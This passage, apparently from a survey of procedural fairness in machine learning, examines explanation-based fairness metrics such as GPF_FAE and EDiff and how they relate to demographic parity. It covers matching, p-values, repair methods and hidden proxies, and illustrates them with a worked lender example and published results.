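The two alternatives to SHAP are much faster. On one processor core, computing a score took 85 seconds on average with SHAP and about a quarter of a second with either alternative. SHAP's time ranged from 2 seconds on the synthetic data to 145 seconds on the credit-card data. Its advantage is that it works with any model, including those without gradients.

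### Too few neighbours

German credit has only 1,000 records, of which 200 were in the test set. Finding 100 close pairs among 200 people is hard, and if the two people in a pair are not alike, a fair model will give them different explanations. Wang and colleagues attributed the score of 0.525 to these poor matches. When they searched all 1,000 records, the average distance within a pair fell from 2.772 to 2.331 and the score rose to 0.708.

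They confirmed the pattern on the Dutch data by limiting the number of people available for matching. With few candidates, the pairs were far apart and a fair model scored low. The score rose as they added candidates and levelled off at about 1,200. They recommend a pool of at least 1,000 but note that the number may vary with the dataset and its number of inputs. The German credit result, 0.708 with exactly 1,000 records, shows that following the recommendation does not guarantee a high score.

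One proposed method for small datasets matches each person with a synthetic record instead of a real member of the other group. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve around every real member of that group, and draws new records from the curves. The auditor generates between 100 and 2,000 candidates and keeps the one nearest to the person being matched. With logistic regressions on the German credit dataset, this gave more accurate scores than matching with real people. Generating more candidates helped only a little.

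A synthetic neighbour can have a combination of inputs that no real person has. The researchers coded categories as numbers, so a synthetic neighbour might fall between two job categories. They recommend synthetic neighbours as a supplement and prefer real pairs wherever data are plentiful.

Coding categories as numbers also distorts how real pairs are matched. If a dataset numbers occupations from 1 to 14 in alphabetical order, the first counts as close to the second and far from the last, however similar or different the jobs are.

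### Matching on a proxy

Someone has to decide which inputs make two people similar, whichever neighbours an auditor uses. Wang and colleagues match on all the inputs, which can hide discrimination that occurs through a proxy.

The lender that awards its bonus point by postcode scores 1. Each applicant from B in a favoured area is paired with one of the few applicants from A who live there, and the two have the same income and postcode. Both get the point, so their attributions are the same. Attributions also match within pairs outside the favoured areas, where neither applicant gets the point. Yet at income level 2 this lender approves most applicants from B and refuses most of those from A.

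GPF_FAE detected the proxy in the synthetic data because almost nobody in one group has a proxy value typical of the other. Even the nearest neighbours across the groups therefore differ on the proxy, and their explanations differ too. This makes GPF_FAE better at detecting a near-perfect proxy than a moderately good one.

If the auditor matched on income alone, most pairs from the postcode lender would include one person with the point and one without, and the test would detect the difference. Popoola and Sheppard likewise define fair explanations by comparing people who are alike in all "task-relevant" inputs, a category that excludes the protected attribute and its proxies. They also warn that the matching in GPF_FAE may be confounded, meaning that matched people can still differ in ways that affect the result.

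But excluding proxies requires a list of them. Income is also correlated with group in the lender's data, and an auditor who refused to match on income would fail the common rule. Dwork and colleagues faced the same difficulty in choosing their distance $d$. Matching on every input avoids the choice by treating every input as a proper basis for the decision.

### What the p-value measures

A p-value depends on the number of pairs as well as the size of the difference. Wang and colleagues tried between 10 and 500 pairs. The fair models' scores hardly changed, but the test detected the unfair models only when it had enough pairs, so an unfair model could pass with 10 pairs and fail with 100. Wang and colleagues chose 100 pairs as a compromise between accuracy and computing time.

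They suggest that using the whole dataset would give the metric's exact value. But a p-value has no such value to approach, except at the extremes. As with significance tests of outcome gaps, even a slight difference will bring the p-value close to zero in a large enough sample. A bank that audits a million customers might fail the audit over a difference that no customer would notice. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, warns that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect.

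The opposite mistake is to treat a high p-value as proof that the groups receive the same treatment. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) illustrates this with the heart rates of two small groups, where the p-value is 0.28. If a difference of up to three beats a minute is unimportant, the data are inconclusive because they can't show that the true difference is that small. It would therefore be careless to report that the heart rates did not differ.

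Tomek and colleagues recommend *equivalence testing*, in which the researcher first states the largest difference that would not matter. The test starts from the assumption that the true difference is larger, and the groups count as equivalent only if the data make that implausible. A small or noisy sample therefore leads to "not shown" instead of a pass. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) developed such tests for the maximum mean discrepancy, so a version of GPF_FAE based on equivalence testing is technically possible.

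Somebody would have to set the margin, because there is no standard one for feature attributions. Drug regulators, by contrast, accept a copy of a medicine as equivalent if the ratio of its measured level in the body to the original's lies between 0.80 and 1.25, with a stated degree of confidence. The choice of margin would be as debatable as the 0.10 limit for outcome gaps, but unlike the 0.05 cut-off for a p-value, it would be a choice about how much unfairness to accept.

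Matching creates another statistical problem. As *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains, the permutation test assumes that, if the groups do not differ, the pooled observations are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Matched pairs break this assumption because each person in one set has a near-double in the other, which makes the two sets more alike than two random halves of the pool.

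A score near 1 is partly a sign of close matching. When two independent samples come from the same source, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages about 0.5 over many runs. The fair models' published scores averaged 0.943 or more on eight of the nine datasets. The apparent failure, German credit's 0.525, is about what an ordinary permutation test would give for a fair model whose pairs were barely matched.

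In practice, a small but consistent bias can go unnoticed. Suppose the lender cuts its bonus for B from one point to a tenth of a point, and an auditor compares only the average attributions of 100 matched pairs. The groups' averages then differ by 0.1 on the group input and are equal on income. But random shuffles put more high earners into one set than the other, and in about four shuffles out of ten this alone produces a difference larger than 0.1. The test would therefore give a p-value of about 0.4 and miss the bonus, although every member of B receives it. The maximum mean discrepancy is sensitive to more than averages and might detect the bonus, depending on the kernel.

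A test designed for pairs would solve this by randomly swapping the two members of each pair. Incomes would then stay balanced in every shuffle, and even the small bonus would stand out.

### Finding the inputs responsible

When a model fails the test, Wang and colleagues repeat it for each input. They compare the input's attributions in the two matched sets and flag the input if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

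On the synthetic data, the method flagged only the protected attribute and its proxy in all ten runs. On Adult, it always flagged sex and relationship. Relationship is an obvious proxy for sex, since about 11,000 people in that dataset are listed as "husband" or "wife". The method flagged working hours and race in only some runs, which the researchers attributed to real differences between the trained networks. The random choice of pairs could also explain some of the variation.

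On the credit-card data, sex was the only input flagged in any run. The other 22 inputs were tested 220 times in total. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would have produced about 11 false alarms, so the method appears to be more conservative than its cut-off implies. One would expect this from shuffling matched pairs as if they were independent.

The test flags the inputs on which explanations differ, but those inputs are not always the cause of unequal treatment. In the model that uses the employer's figure for A and the tax office's for B, the attribution for group is zero for everyone, because group affects the prediction only in combination with the two figures. The test would therefore flag both income figures but not group. Deleting the flagged inputs would remove everything the lender knows about income and keep group, which caused the unequal treatment.

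### Two repairs

The simpler fix is to delete the flagged inputs and retrain the model. This raised GPF_FAE on all nine datasets, to 1 or close to 1 on six of them. The outcome gaps also narrowed considerably, and many fell below 0.10.

The other repair keeps the trained model and adjusts it. It adds a penalty for sensitivity to the flagged inputs:

$$L' = L + \alpha \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{flagged}} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k^{(i)}}\right|$$

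Here $L$ is the model's usual prediction error, $m$ is the number of people in the training data, and the fraction with $\partial$ is how fast the error changes with person $i$'s value for input $k$. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Low values left the flagged inputs with much of their influence, and very high values ruined the model's accuracy. Values between 10 and 20 worked well, and Wang and colleagues used 15.

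| Dataset | Inputs flagged, average | Original accuracy | Inputs deleted | Model adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2.8 | 85.1% | 84.9% | 84.0% |
| Dutch | 2.1 | 83.7% | 82.0% | 80.7% |
| LSAT | 1.5 | 89.9% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| COMPAS | 1.4 | 68.1% | 68.0% | 67.9% |
| Unfair German | 3.1 | 79.7% | 78.0% | 76.7% |
| Unfair KDD | 5.5 | 94.0% | 93.3% | 91.9% |
| Unfair Bank | 1.4 | 86.2% | 86.1% | 85.4% |
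| Unfair Default | 1.0 | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Synthetic | 2.0 | 83.1% | 81.1% | 77.6% |
| Mean | | 83.3% | 82.5% | 81.5% |

On average, deleting inputs reduced accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and adjusting the model reduced it by 1.8. The repairs took about 3 and 25 seconds respectively. The argument for adjusting the model is that it changes the model's behaviour less. In a plot of the credit-card models, the adjusted network's boundary between approval and refusal was nearly the same as the original's, while the retrained network's was noticeably different.

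Part of the drop in accuracy may not make the model worse, because the labels themselves are biased. In the synthetic data, group membership and its proxy help determine the label, so a model that ignores both matches the labels less closely.

The adjustment uses a penalty like one that Dimanov and colleagues had applied to the protected attribute alone, to show that a developer could push its attribution towards zero while the model's outcomes stayed unfair. Wang and colleagues extend the penalty to the flagged proxies. Because GPF_FAE is calculated from attributions, a repair that suppresses them could raise the score by more than it improves the process. The outcome gaps also shrank after the adjustment, so it changed the predictions as well as the explanations, but the gaps shrank only "to some extent". An auditor has more reason to check the outcomes of an adjusted model than those of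 a model trained without the flagged inputs.

Deletion can also be the wrong remedy, as in Kusner and colleagues' car-insurance example, where deleting race would bring back the overcharging. Both repairs also change a model only after it has failed, whereas *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025), by the team that proposed them, builds GPF_FAE into training.

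## Why a model can pass one test and fail the other, 2025

### The algebra of a linear score

The lender's common rule treats applicants with the same income alike but leaves a gap in approval rates between groups. The bonus rule closes that gap by treating some applicants with the same income differently. Algebra shows why a lender can seldom avoid both problems.

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of a person's inputs. Input $i$ has weight $w_i$ and averages $\bar{x}_{i,A}$ in group A and $\bar{x}_{i,B}$ in group B. Let $w_s$ be the points that every member of A gets for belonging to A, which is a negative number if the model favours B. The gap between the groups' average scores is then

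$$\bar{f}_A - \bar{f}_B = \sum_i w_i\,(\bar{x}_{i,A} - \bar{x}_{i,B}) + w_s$$

The sum comes from differences in the groups' inputs, and $w_s$ comes from the use of group membership. If the model ignores membership, $w_s$ is zero and the gap equals the sum. The groups' average scores are equal only if $w_s$ cancels the sum. A model can therefore ignore membership and produce equal average scores only if the weighted differences in inputs add up to zero.

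Income level averages 2.4 in A and 2.0 in B, and its weight is 1, so the common rule leaves a gap of 0.4 in average scores. A bonus of 0.4 for B would close the gap. The bonus rule adds a full point, which is too much and gives B an average of 3.0.

With the cut-off at 3, a bonus of 0.4 is too small to equalize approval rates. It changes no decisions, because a level-2 applicant from B scores only 2.4. The rates stay at 60% and 40% until the bonus reaches one point, and at two points the lender would approve everyone in B. If the lender lowered the cut-off to 2.4, a bonus of 0.4 would produce the same decisions as a one-point bonus with the cut-off at 3.

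The lender could have an equal process and equal average scores if B did better on some other input. For example, if the score also included a grade for years with the same employer, and B averaged 0.4 higher on it, that would cancel the difference in income. The lender could also stop using income, but would then lose the information it provides about repayment.

A model with $w_s = 0$ can still discriminate through a proxy. If the lender gives the bonus point to residents of postcodes where 90% of B and 10% of A live, the postcode adds $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$ to the sum. The bonus then appears in the formula as a difference in inputs.

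Economists have split group gaps in a similar way since 1973, when Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca each published a version. As *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) explains, labour economists use it to find how much of a wage gap reflects differences in workers' characteristics. Their version lets the weights differ by group:

$$\bar{f}_A - \bar{f}_B = \underbrace{\sum_i w_{i,A}(\bar{x}_{i,A}-\bar{x}_{i,B})}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{\sum_i (w_{i,A}-w_{i,B})\,\bar{x}_{i,B} + (c_A - c_B)}_{\text{unexplained}}$$

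Here $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the points each group starts with. The split depends on which weights analysts use in the explained part. According to *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026), they may also use B's weights or an average of both groups' weights.

The unexplained part can be zero even when the process is unequal. This happens with the lender that scores A on the employer's income figure and B on the tax office's, where the two figures always agree. The explained part is 0.4. The employer's figure adds 2.0 to the unexplained part and the tax office's figure subtracts 2.0, so an auditor who looked only at their sum would find no unequal treatment.

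Correcting a linear model for demographic parity can change its weights on inputs other than the protected attribute. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) calculates these changes and splits the bias into the part that comes directly from the protected attribute and the part that comes through correlated inputs.

### Comparing everyone or comparing like with like

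*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) treats demographic parity as equivalent to a SHAP value near zero for the protected attribute. The lender's two rules show that neither implies the other. When SHAP values are computed as if the inputs were independent, group has a value of zero under the common rule, which violates demographic parity, and a large value under the bonus rule, which satisfies it. In *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023), Mougan, State and colleagues prove that the equivalence holds for a linear model with statistically independent inputs, and give a counterexample with dependent inputs.

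A proposed stricter standard, *equal treatment*, requires the attributions to have the same distribution in both groups. The test is to train a second classifier to guess people's group from their attributions. The model passes if those guesses are no better than chance.

Equal treatment in this sense guarantees demographic parity. A person's SHAP values add up to the prediction, apart from a constant, so if the lists of values have the same distribution in both groups, the predictions do too. Demographic parity doesn't guarantee equal treatment, however. In one example, a model adds two inputs whose distributions are swapped between the groups, so the predictions have the same distribution in both groups even though the SHAP values don't.

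This guarantee seems to conflict with the evidence from Wang and colleagues, whose COMPAS model had matching explanations but unequal outcomes. The difference is that GPF_FAE compares only similar people, while Mougan and colleagues compare everyone. The same choice exists for outcomes. *Conditional demographic parity* compares approval rates among people who share certain legitimate inputs, and Begley and colleagues extended their Shapley method to it. For the lender, with income as the legitimate input, the results are:

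| What the auditor compares | Everyone in each group | People with the same income |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Common rule fails, bonus rule passes | Common rule passes, bonus rule fails |
| Explanations | Both rules fail | Common rule passes, bonus rule fails |

Much of the conflict between procedural and distributive tests therefore comes from which people the auditor compares. An outcome test that compares only people with equal incomes gives the same result as the procedural test on both rules.

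Mougan and colleagues present their standard as expressing a view they associate with Milton Friedman and Robert Nozick, that people deserve equal treatment whatever the outcome. This is questionable, because a lender that applies one rule to everybody fails their test if one group is richer, and a model can pass only if it also equalises outcomes.

### Training a network to reason alike

*Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, which Ziming Wang and three co-authors released in January 2025, tests how data and process combine in trained networks. The team first needed a way to make a network's process fair during training. They couldn't use GPF_FAE because training requires a quantity that changes smoothly with the network's weights, and a permutation p-value doesn't. SHAP was also too slow to recalculate in each of 300 rounds.

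The team replaced both. Before training, the program finds each person's nearest neighbour in the other group. In each round, it calculates the gradients for both members of every pair and adds the differences to the usual prediction error:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left\lVert e_1^{(j)} - e_2^{(j)} \right\rVert_1$$

Here $e_1^{(j)}$ and $e_2^{(j)}$ are the gradients for the two members of pair $j$, $k$ is the number of pairs, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.5 on every dataset. Training took 8.6 seconds on average instead of 4.2.

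These are the averages over ten runs, before and after adding the penalty:

| Dataset | GPF_FAE | Parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.013 → 0.747 | 0.180 → 0.154 | 85.1% → 84.0% |
| Unfair Bank | 0.002 → 0.993 | 0.150 → 0.069 | 86.2% → 83.0% |
| COMPAS | 0.619 → 0.982 | 0.239 → 0.261 | 68.1% → 68.3% |
| Unfair Default | 0.000 → 0.938 | 0.126 → 0.058 | 79.7% → 79.5% |
| Unfair KDD | 0.000 → 0.952 | 0.104 → 0.026 | 94.0% → 92.8% |
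| LSAT | 0.422 → 0.808 | 0.201 → 0.063 | 89.9% → 89.5% |
| Synthetic | 0.049 → 1.000 | 0.336 → 0.222 | 88.6% → 87.2% |
| Mean | 0.158 → 0.917 | 0.191 → 0.122 | 84.4% → 83.5% |

The process became much fairer, but accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. The SHAP values of the protected attribute shrank almost to zero on all seven datasets, and the outcome gap narrowed on six of them.

Plain gradients can miss a bonus for group membership, however. Under the bonus rule, each income level adds one point to the score, as does membership of B, and these effects are the same for every applicant. Two matched applicants therefore have identical gradients, and a penalty calculated from the score would be zero. A neural network's gradients vary from person to person, which is presumably why the penalty worked in these experiments.

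COMPAS was the exception, as its parity gap rose from 0.239 to 0.261 even though its GPF_FAE score also rose. The ordinary COMPAS network had shown no clear preference on race, so the penalty had little process bias to remove. The remaining gap came mainly from other inputs that differ between the groups. The increase of 0.022 is small and could be chance variation between runs.

More surprisingly, the gap in COMPAS predictions is about twice the gap in the labels, which is 0.132. A cut-off can magnify a small difference. Suppose people with many prior offences reoffend 55% of the time and those with few do so 45% of the time. A classifier that predicts the more likely outcome flags everyone with many prior offences and nobody else. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other have many prior offences, the groups' reoffending rates are 53% and 47%, but the classifier flags 80% and 20% of them.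 The gap is 0.06 in the labels and 0.60 in the predictions, even though the classifier applies the same process to everyone.

### Biased data and biased process

The team then trained networks under all four combinations of biased or unbiased data and fair or unfair process. It counted a dataset as biased if the groups' rates of favourable labels differed. To make unbiased versions of the real datasets, it used *learning fair representations*, a method that re-encodes each record to keep its useful information while hiding the person's group. For the unbiased synthetic data, it gave both groups the same chance of a favourable label.

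To make a process unfair, the team reversed the penalty, rewarding the network when its explanations for matched people differed. This failed at first on the re-encoded data, because the data no longer contained any information about group. The team therefore created two versions with a group added back. One restored people's real group, which still correlates with the labels. The other randomly assigned each person to one of two fake groups with equal probability, so that the data were unbiased with respect to the fake group.

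The table gives the parity gap for each combination, with the fake group in the third column for the real datasets:

| Dataset | Unbiased data, fair process | Biased data, fair process | Unbiased data, unfair process | Biased data, unfair process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.018 | 0.055 | 0.375 | 0.178 |
| Bank | 0.003 | 0.069 | 0.284 | 0.203 |
| COMPAS | 0.053 | 0.261 | 0.328 | 0.284 |
| Default | 0.007 | 0.058 | 0.466 | 0.146 |
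| KDD | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.206 | 0.170 |
| LSAT | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.438 | 0.255 |
| Synthetic | 0.012 | 0.222 | 0.124 | 0.342 |

GPF_FAE was at least 0.88 for every fair process and below 0.04 for every unfair one. With unbiased data and a fair process, outcomes were nearly equal between groups. Biased data alone widened the gap in outcomes by a statistically significant amount on every dataset, but the gap exceeded 0.10 only on COMPAS and the synthetic data. An unfair process produced a gap above 0.10 in every case, even when the groups were imaginary.

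The synthetic result can be reproduced by hand. About 65% of the advantaged group and 35% of the other group have a favourable label, a gap of 0.30. The two legitimate inputs depend only on the label, so a model that uses only those inputs has the same error rates in both groups. If its true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate by $d$, its parity gap is $0.30 \times d$. Half the labels are favourable and the model is right 87.2% of the time, so $d$ is about 0.74 and the gap is about 0.22, which matches the experiment's 0.222.

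This model therefore satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity. The team says it reached similar conclusions using equal opportunity and equalized odds, but that can't be true in this case. A model that uses only those two inputs has equal error rates across groups, however much their label rates differ.

The calculation also shows how broad the team's definition of "bias" is. The labels in the synthetic data are correct by construction, yet the definition counts them as biased because the groups have different base rates. A gap in real labels might reflect prejudice, past disadvantage or a difference that nobody would call unfair, and the definition covers all three.

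The smallest gaps under biased data also need some caution. The team raised $\alpha$ to 3 on Adult and 2 on LSAT to get a fairer process. The gap on LSAT fell from 0.063 to 0.004, although the gap in its labels is 0.198. A network can reduce the penalty by using the inputs in the same way for matched people, but also by responding less to every input. A network that gave everybody the same prediction would have no penalty and no parity gap. Some of the fall may therefore have come from a weaker response to the inputs rather than a fairer use of them.

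### Whether process matters more than data

The team concludes that an unfair process affects outcomes much more than biased data does. Across the seven datasets, the average gap is 0.10 with biased data alone and 0.32 with an unfair process alone. But the team chose how strongly to bias each model, and a smaller weight on the reversed penalty would have produced a smaller gap. The weight was 0.10 for the fake groups, 0.40 for the unbiased synthetic data and 0.02 for the biased datasets.

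The strength of the data bias was also partly the team's choice. The bank, credit-card and KDD data were again the "Unfair" versions, with duplicated favourable cases. In the synthetic data, the experimenter sets the bias as a number. When the team raised it in 50 steps while keeping the process fair, the outcome gap grew steadily.

On all six real datasets, models with only an unfair process had wider gaps than models with both kinds of bias, which would not be expected if the two kinds added up. The stronger penalty doesn't fully explain this, because the result held when the team restored people's real groups and used a weight of 0.02, the same as in the biased datasets. Re-encoding had changed the other inputs, and the same weight apparently produced more process bias on the new records.

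The claim doesn't hold in all of the team's own results. On the synthetic data, biased data alone produced a gap of 0.222, and an unfair process alone produced a gap of 0.124. On COMPAS, making the process unfair added only 0.023 to the gap when the data were already biased.

For one linear model, an auditor can say which source of the gap in average scores is larger, because both terms of the formula are in the same units. Under the bonus rule, income contributes 0.4 points and group membership contributes −1. The experiments don't establish a comparable ratio for machine learning in general.

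### Biases that cancel

To show that a biased process can offset biased data, the team again used logistic regressions with a hand-set weight on the protected attribute. The models used only that attribute and the inputs weakly correlated with it. The team tried 100 weights, both negative and positive.

When the weight was zero, GPF_FAE was 1 or close to it, but a parity gap remained. Moving the weight in favour of the advantaged group lowered GPF_FAE and widened the gap. Moving it in favour of the disadvantaged group lowered GPF_FAE in the same way, but the gap first shrank, then grew again once the process bias outweighed the data bias. At the turning point, outcomes were roughly equal but the process was unfair.

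A logistic regression applies a curve and a cut-off to a linear score, so the formula for average scores predicts this pattern. The experiment confirms that the pattern still holds after the cut-off is applied on seven datasets. The team repeated the experiment on the synthetic data with 2,500 combinations of data bias and process bias, including data that favoured the usually disadvantaged group. Biases in the same direction always widened the gap, and opposite biases offset each other.

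The sweep also shows why the two kinds of fairness sometimes improve together and sometimes conflict. If a model favours the advantaged group, reducing that preference improves both. Once the preference is gone, closing the rest of the gap requires favouring the other group, which reduces procedural fairness. Popoola and Sheppard call the two kinds of fairness independent. That is right in the sense that neither guarantees the other, but for a given dataset, changing one usually changes the other.

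In ordinary models, procedural and distributive unfairness often occur together. Across the three census datasets that Papanikou and colleagues studied, LIME's average attributions for sex differed more between men and women where the outcome gap was wider. This pattern depends on the explanation method. With SHAP, the attribution difference was smallest in Adult, although the outcome gap was smallest in California.

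### Training for equal outcomes

Developers who train a model for demographic parity don't usually set the weight on group membership by hand. The team tested three common methods: adding a penalty for the gap in outcomes between groups, training under a limit on that gap, and adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to infer people's group from the first model's predictions. All three greatly reduced the gap.

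GPF_FAE stayed close to zero. On COMPAS and LSAT, where networks with ordinary training had passed the test, the process became unfair. According to the SHAP values, the protected attribute had either favoured the advantaged group or had no clear effect before the correction, but afterwards it favoured the disadvantaged group on every dataset. The networks learned this preference without anyone specifying it.

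This finding and Yang and Howe's can both be correct, although they seem to conflict. Yang and Howe found that penalising unfair outcomes usually made the groups' explanations more alike, but they averaged attributions over whole groups. A bonus that offsets differences in circumstances can bring those averages closer together while pushing the explanations for matched people further apart.

Targeting parity doesn't always achieve it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested a method that adjusts a model's decisions after training. On one set of law-school data, the method cut the parity gap by 96% to 97% in all three models. On COMPAS, it helped only one of three models, and the other two ended with a gap of 0.714. That figure depended on groups of fewer than 30 people in the test data. On healthcare data, the method raised one model's gap from 0.089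 to 0.253.

Some researchers train models for both kinds of fairness at once. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) uses a single objective that combines accuracy, outcome fairness and similar explanations for people with the same true label. On four datasets, its method made explanations depend much less on group while keeping accuracy and outcome fairness competitive with other methods. This is consistent with the algebra because the method can change the weights on all the inputs and aims for small gaps instead of none.

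Reducing the weight on an input can hurt the group that the developer wants to help. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues describe a model in which income raises acceptance rates for both sexes, but more for men. Reducing the weight on income narrows the gap but lowers both rates. If marital status helps men and hurts women, reducing its weight narrows the gap by lowering men's rate and raising women's. Someone who wants more equality without harming women would prefer to reduce the weight on marital status.

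### Hiding the bonus

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) asked what happens when developers want equal outcomes but won't give the model anyone's group membership when it makes decisions. Many methods use the protected attribute during training and withhold it afterwards, so the model has to rely on proxies for group membership to determine whom to favor.

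The researchers proved that, with accurate estimates of each person's chances, the most accurate rule with equal approval rates sets a separate cut-off for each group and approves the people with the best chances in each. The lender's bonus rule has this form, since adding a point to B's scores is the same as lowering B's cut-off by a point. The law may or may not permit separate cut-offs.

In an example with invented hiring data, past employers had hired on experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women generally had longer hair. A method that hid people's sex nearly equalised the hiring rates by rewarding long hair. As a result, several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience lost jobs they would otherwise have got, while some less experienced men with long hair were hired.

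The researchers produced a milder version of this using real records of about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme, where men and women had almost equal admission rates. They relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected, trained a model on the altered data, and corrected it without giving it sex as an input. Of the 43 students who lost a place through the correction, five were women whose other inputs resembled those of men.

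| Method | Women's admission rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| No correction | 71.4% |
| Correction with sex hidden | 77.6% |
| Separate cut-offs, at the same accuracy | 78.3% |

Separate cut-offs could bring the ratio to about 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. The correction with sex hidden reached at most 77.6%. On census income data, hiding sex lowered the ratio from 31% to 29%, while separate cut-offs raised it to 52.9% at the same accuracy.

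A visible bonus is also easier to debate than a hidden one. People can argue about whether one point is too much, but few could tell from a network's weights that it rewards long hair. These examples suggest that hiding the protected attribute, which is meant to keep the model from treating people differently by group, mainly makes the different treatment less accurate and harder to see.

### Unequal treatment or correction

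People disagree about whether a bonus for a disadvantaged group is fair, and critics regard it as unequal treatment. Mougan and colleagues object that equalising outcomes can force a model to prefer people from one group over people from another with better prospects. The 2025 team considers a model that reaches parity this way fair in its results but still unfair in its data and process. Germino, Zhao and colleagues add in *Explanation Difference* that judging groups by different criteria can create incentives that perpetuate social biases. Under the bonus rule, for instance, a level-2 applicant from A has a reason to raise their income that an equally paid applicant from B doesn't have.

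Defenders regard the same bonus as a correction. In the altered admissions data, the labels understated how many women deserved a place, so a lower cut-off for women would have partly corrected the error. Lipton and colleagues accept that favouring a disadvantaged group may correct for past discrimination or for information missing from the data, but say that in other settings people may see it as discrimination. They cite Asian students in American higher education, whom they describe as both over-represented and discriminated against. A rule based on representation alone would treat these students as advantaged.

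Part of the disagreement is about what is wrong with the data. Suppose the lender's records understate every income in B by one level because they omit informal earnings. An applicant from B recorded at level 2 then earns as much as an applicant from A at level 3, and the bonus treats equal incomes equally. Now suppose the records are accurate but employers have underpaid B. The applicant from B then has less money to repay with, and the bonus makes the lender compensate for an injustice that employers committed. There may be good reasons for that too, but they depend on who should bear the cost of compensation, which better measurement can't settle.

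GPF_FAE uses the recorded incomes, so it gives the bonus rule the same low score whether the records are right or wrong. It would also give a low score to a bonus of the same size for the richer group.

The 2025 team recommends removing bias from the data first and then training a model with a fair process, which it considers better than offsetting one bias with another. But a lender could add one level to the recorded income of everyone in B, apply the common rule, and make the same decisions as under the bonus rule. An auditor would find this process fair if they started from the altered records, but unfair if they started from the originals. Cleaning the data is easy to defend when the original records were wrong. When they were right, it is the same compensation as the bonus, applied earlier, and critics of the bonus have the same reason to object.

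Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* for a narrower repair that corrects the objectionable influences on the data and leaves the neutral ones unaffected. They warn that a method that ignores the neutral influences risks "disguised procedural unfairness". Under their approach, the lender would correct for the missing informal earnings without changing how income counts for everyone else. Someone still has to decide whether low pay from a prejudiced employer is an objectionable influence on a loan application or a neutral fact about what the applicant can repay.

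## Changing only the protected attribute, 2025

GPF_FAE requires pairs of similar people from different groups, and small datasets may not contain enough of them. In October 2025, Germino and colleagues published *Explanation Difference* (EDiff), a metric that needs no such pairs. It compares the model's explanation for each person with its explanation for a copy of that person's record in which only the protected attribute differs.

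### Calculating EDiff

An auditor calculates EDiff in four steps:

1. Copy every record and switch the protected attribute in the copy, leaving all other inputs as they are.
2. Calculate feature attributions for both versions.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two attributions of each input.
4. Average these differences over all people, then add up the averages for all inputs.

For $n$ people and $d$ inputs, this gives

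$$\mathrm{EDiff} = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|\phi_j(x_i \mid s=A)-\phi_j(x_i \mid s=B)\Big|$$

where $\phi_j(x_i \mid s=A)$ is the attribution of input $j$ when person $i$'s record gives their group as A. The ideal value is 0.

Under the lender's bonus rule, if we treat the inputs as independent, the score attributions for an applicant from A at income level 2 are −0.2 for income and −0.5 for group. In the copy, where the group is B, they are −0.2 and +0.5. The differences, 0 for income and 1 for group, are the same for all 200 applicants, so EDiff is 1. Under the common rule, switching the group changes nothing, so EDiff is 0.

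Both versions of a record have the same income, so group A being richer can't produce a difference. Adding up all the inputs also detects unequal treatment that the attribution for group alone does not. In the model that uses the employer's income figure for A and the tax office's for B, group has an attribution of zero, and switching the group changes no decision. But the switch moves attribution from one income figure to the other, and EDiff is 0.8.

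Germino and colleagues accept an EDiff above 0 because they expect a model to treat groups somewhat differently to correct for social bias. They look for "the minimal disparity necessary to achieve fair results". For a linear score with independent inputs, EDiff is the size of the bonus for group membership. The lender needs a bonus of 0.4 to equalise the groups' average scores without changing the weight on income, so the smallest EDiff that achieves this is 0.4.

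### Scores, decisions and units

EDiff depends on the scale of the scores. If the lender multiplied every score and the cut-off by 100, the decisions would stay the same, but the bonus rule's EDiff would rise from 1 to 100.

The lender could also reduce its bonus to 0.01 and its cut-off to 2.01. At level 2, it would still approve everyone from B and refuse everyone from A, but EDiff for the score would be only 0.01. Explaining the decision, coded as 1 or 0, instead of the score avoids this problem. EDiff is then 0.36 with either bonus, because the decisions are identical.

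*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* uses a metric, GCIG, that keeps a person's record unchanged and calculates integrated gradients from two reference inputs, one for each group. Each reference input is the average of the group's members who have the same label as that person. The paper rescales each list of attributions to the same length before comparing them, which makes models with different units comparable. Rescaling also discards differences in strength, so two lists with the same proportions count as equal even if one is ten times larger.

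### Training for three goals

Germino and colleagues also used EDiff to train neural networks. Their loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise, has three parts with equal weights:

$$L = L_{F1} + L_{SP} + L_{\mathrm{EDiff}}$$

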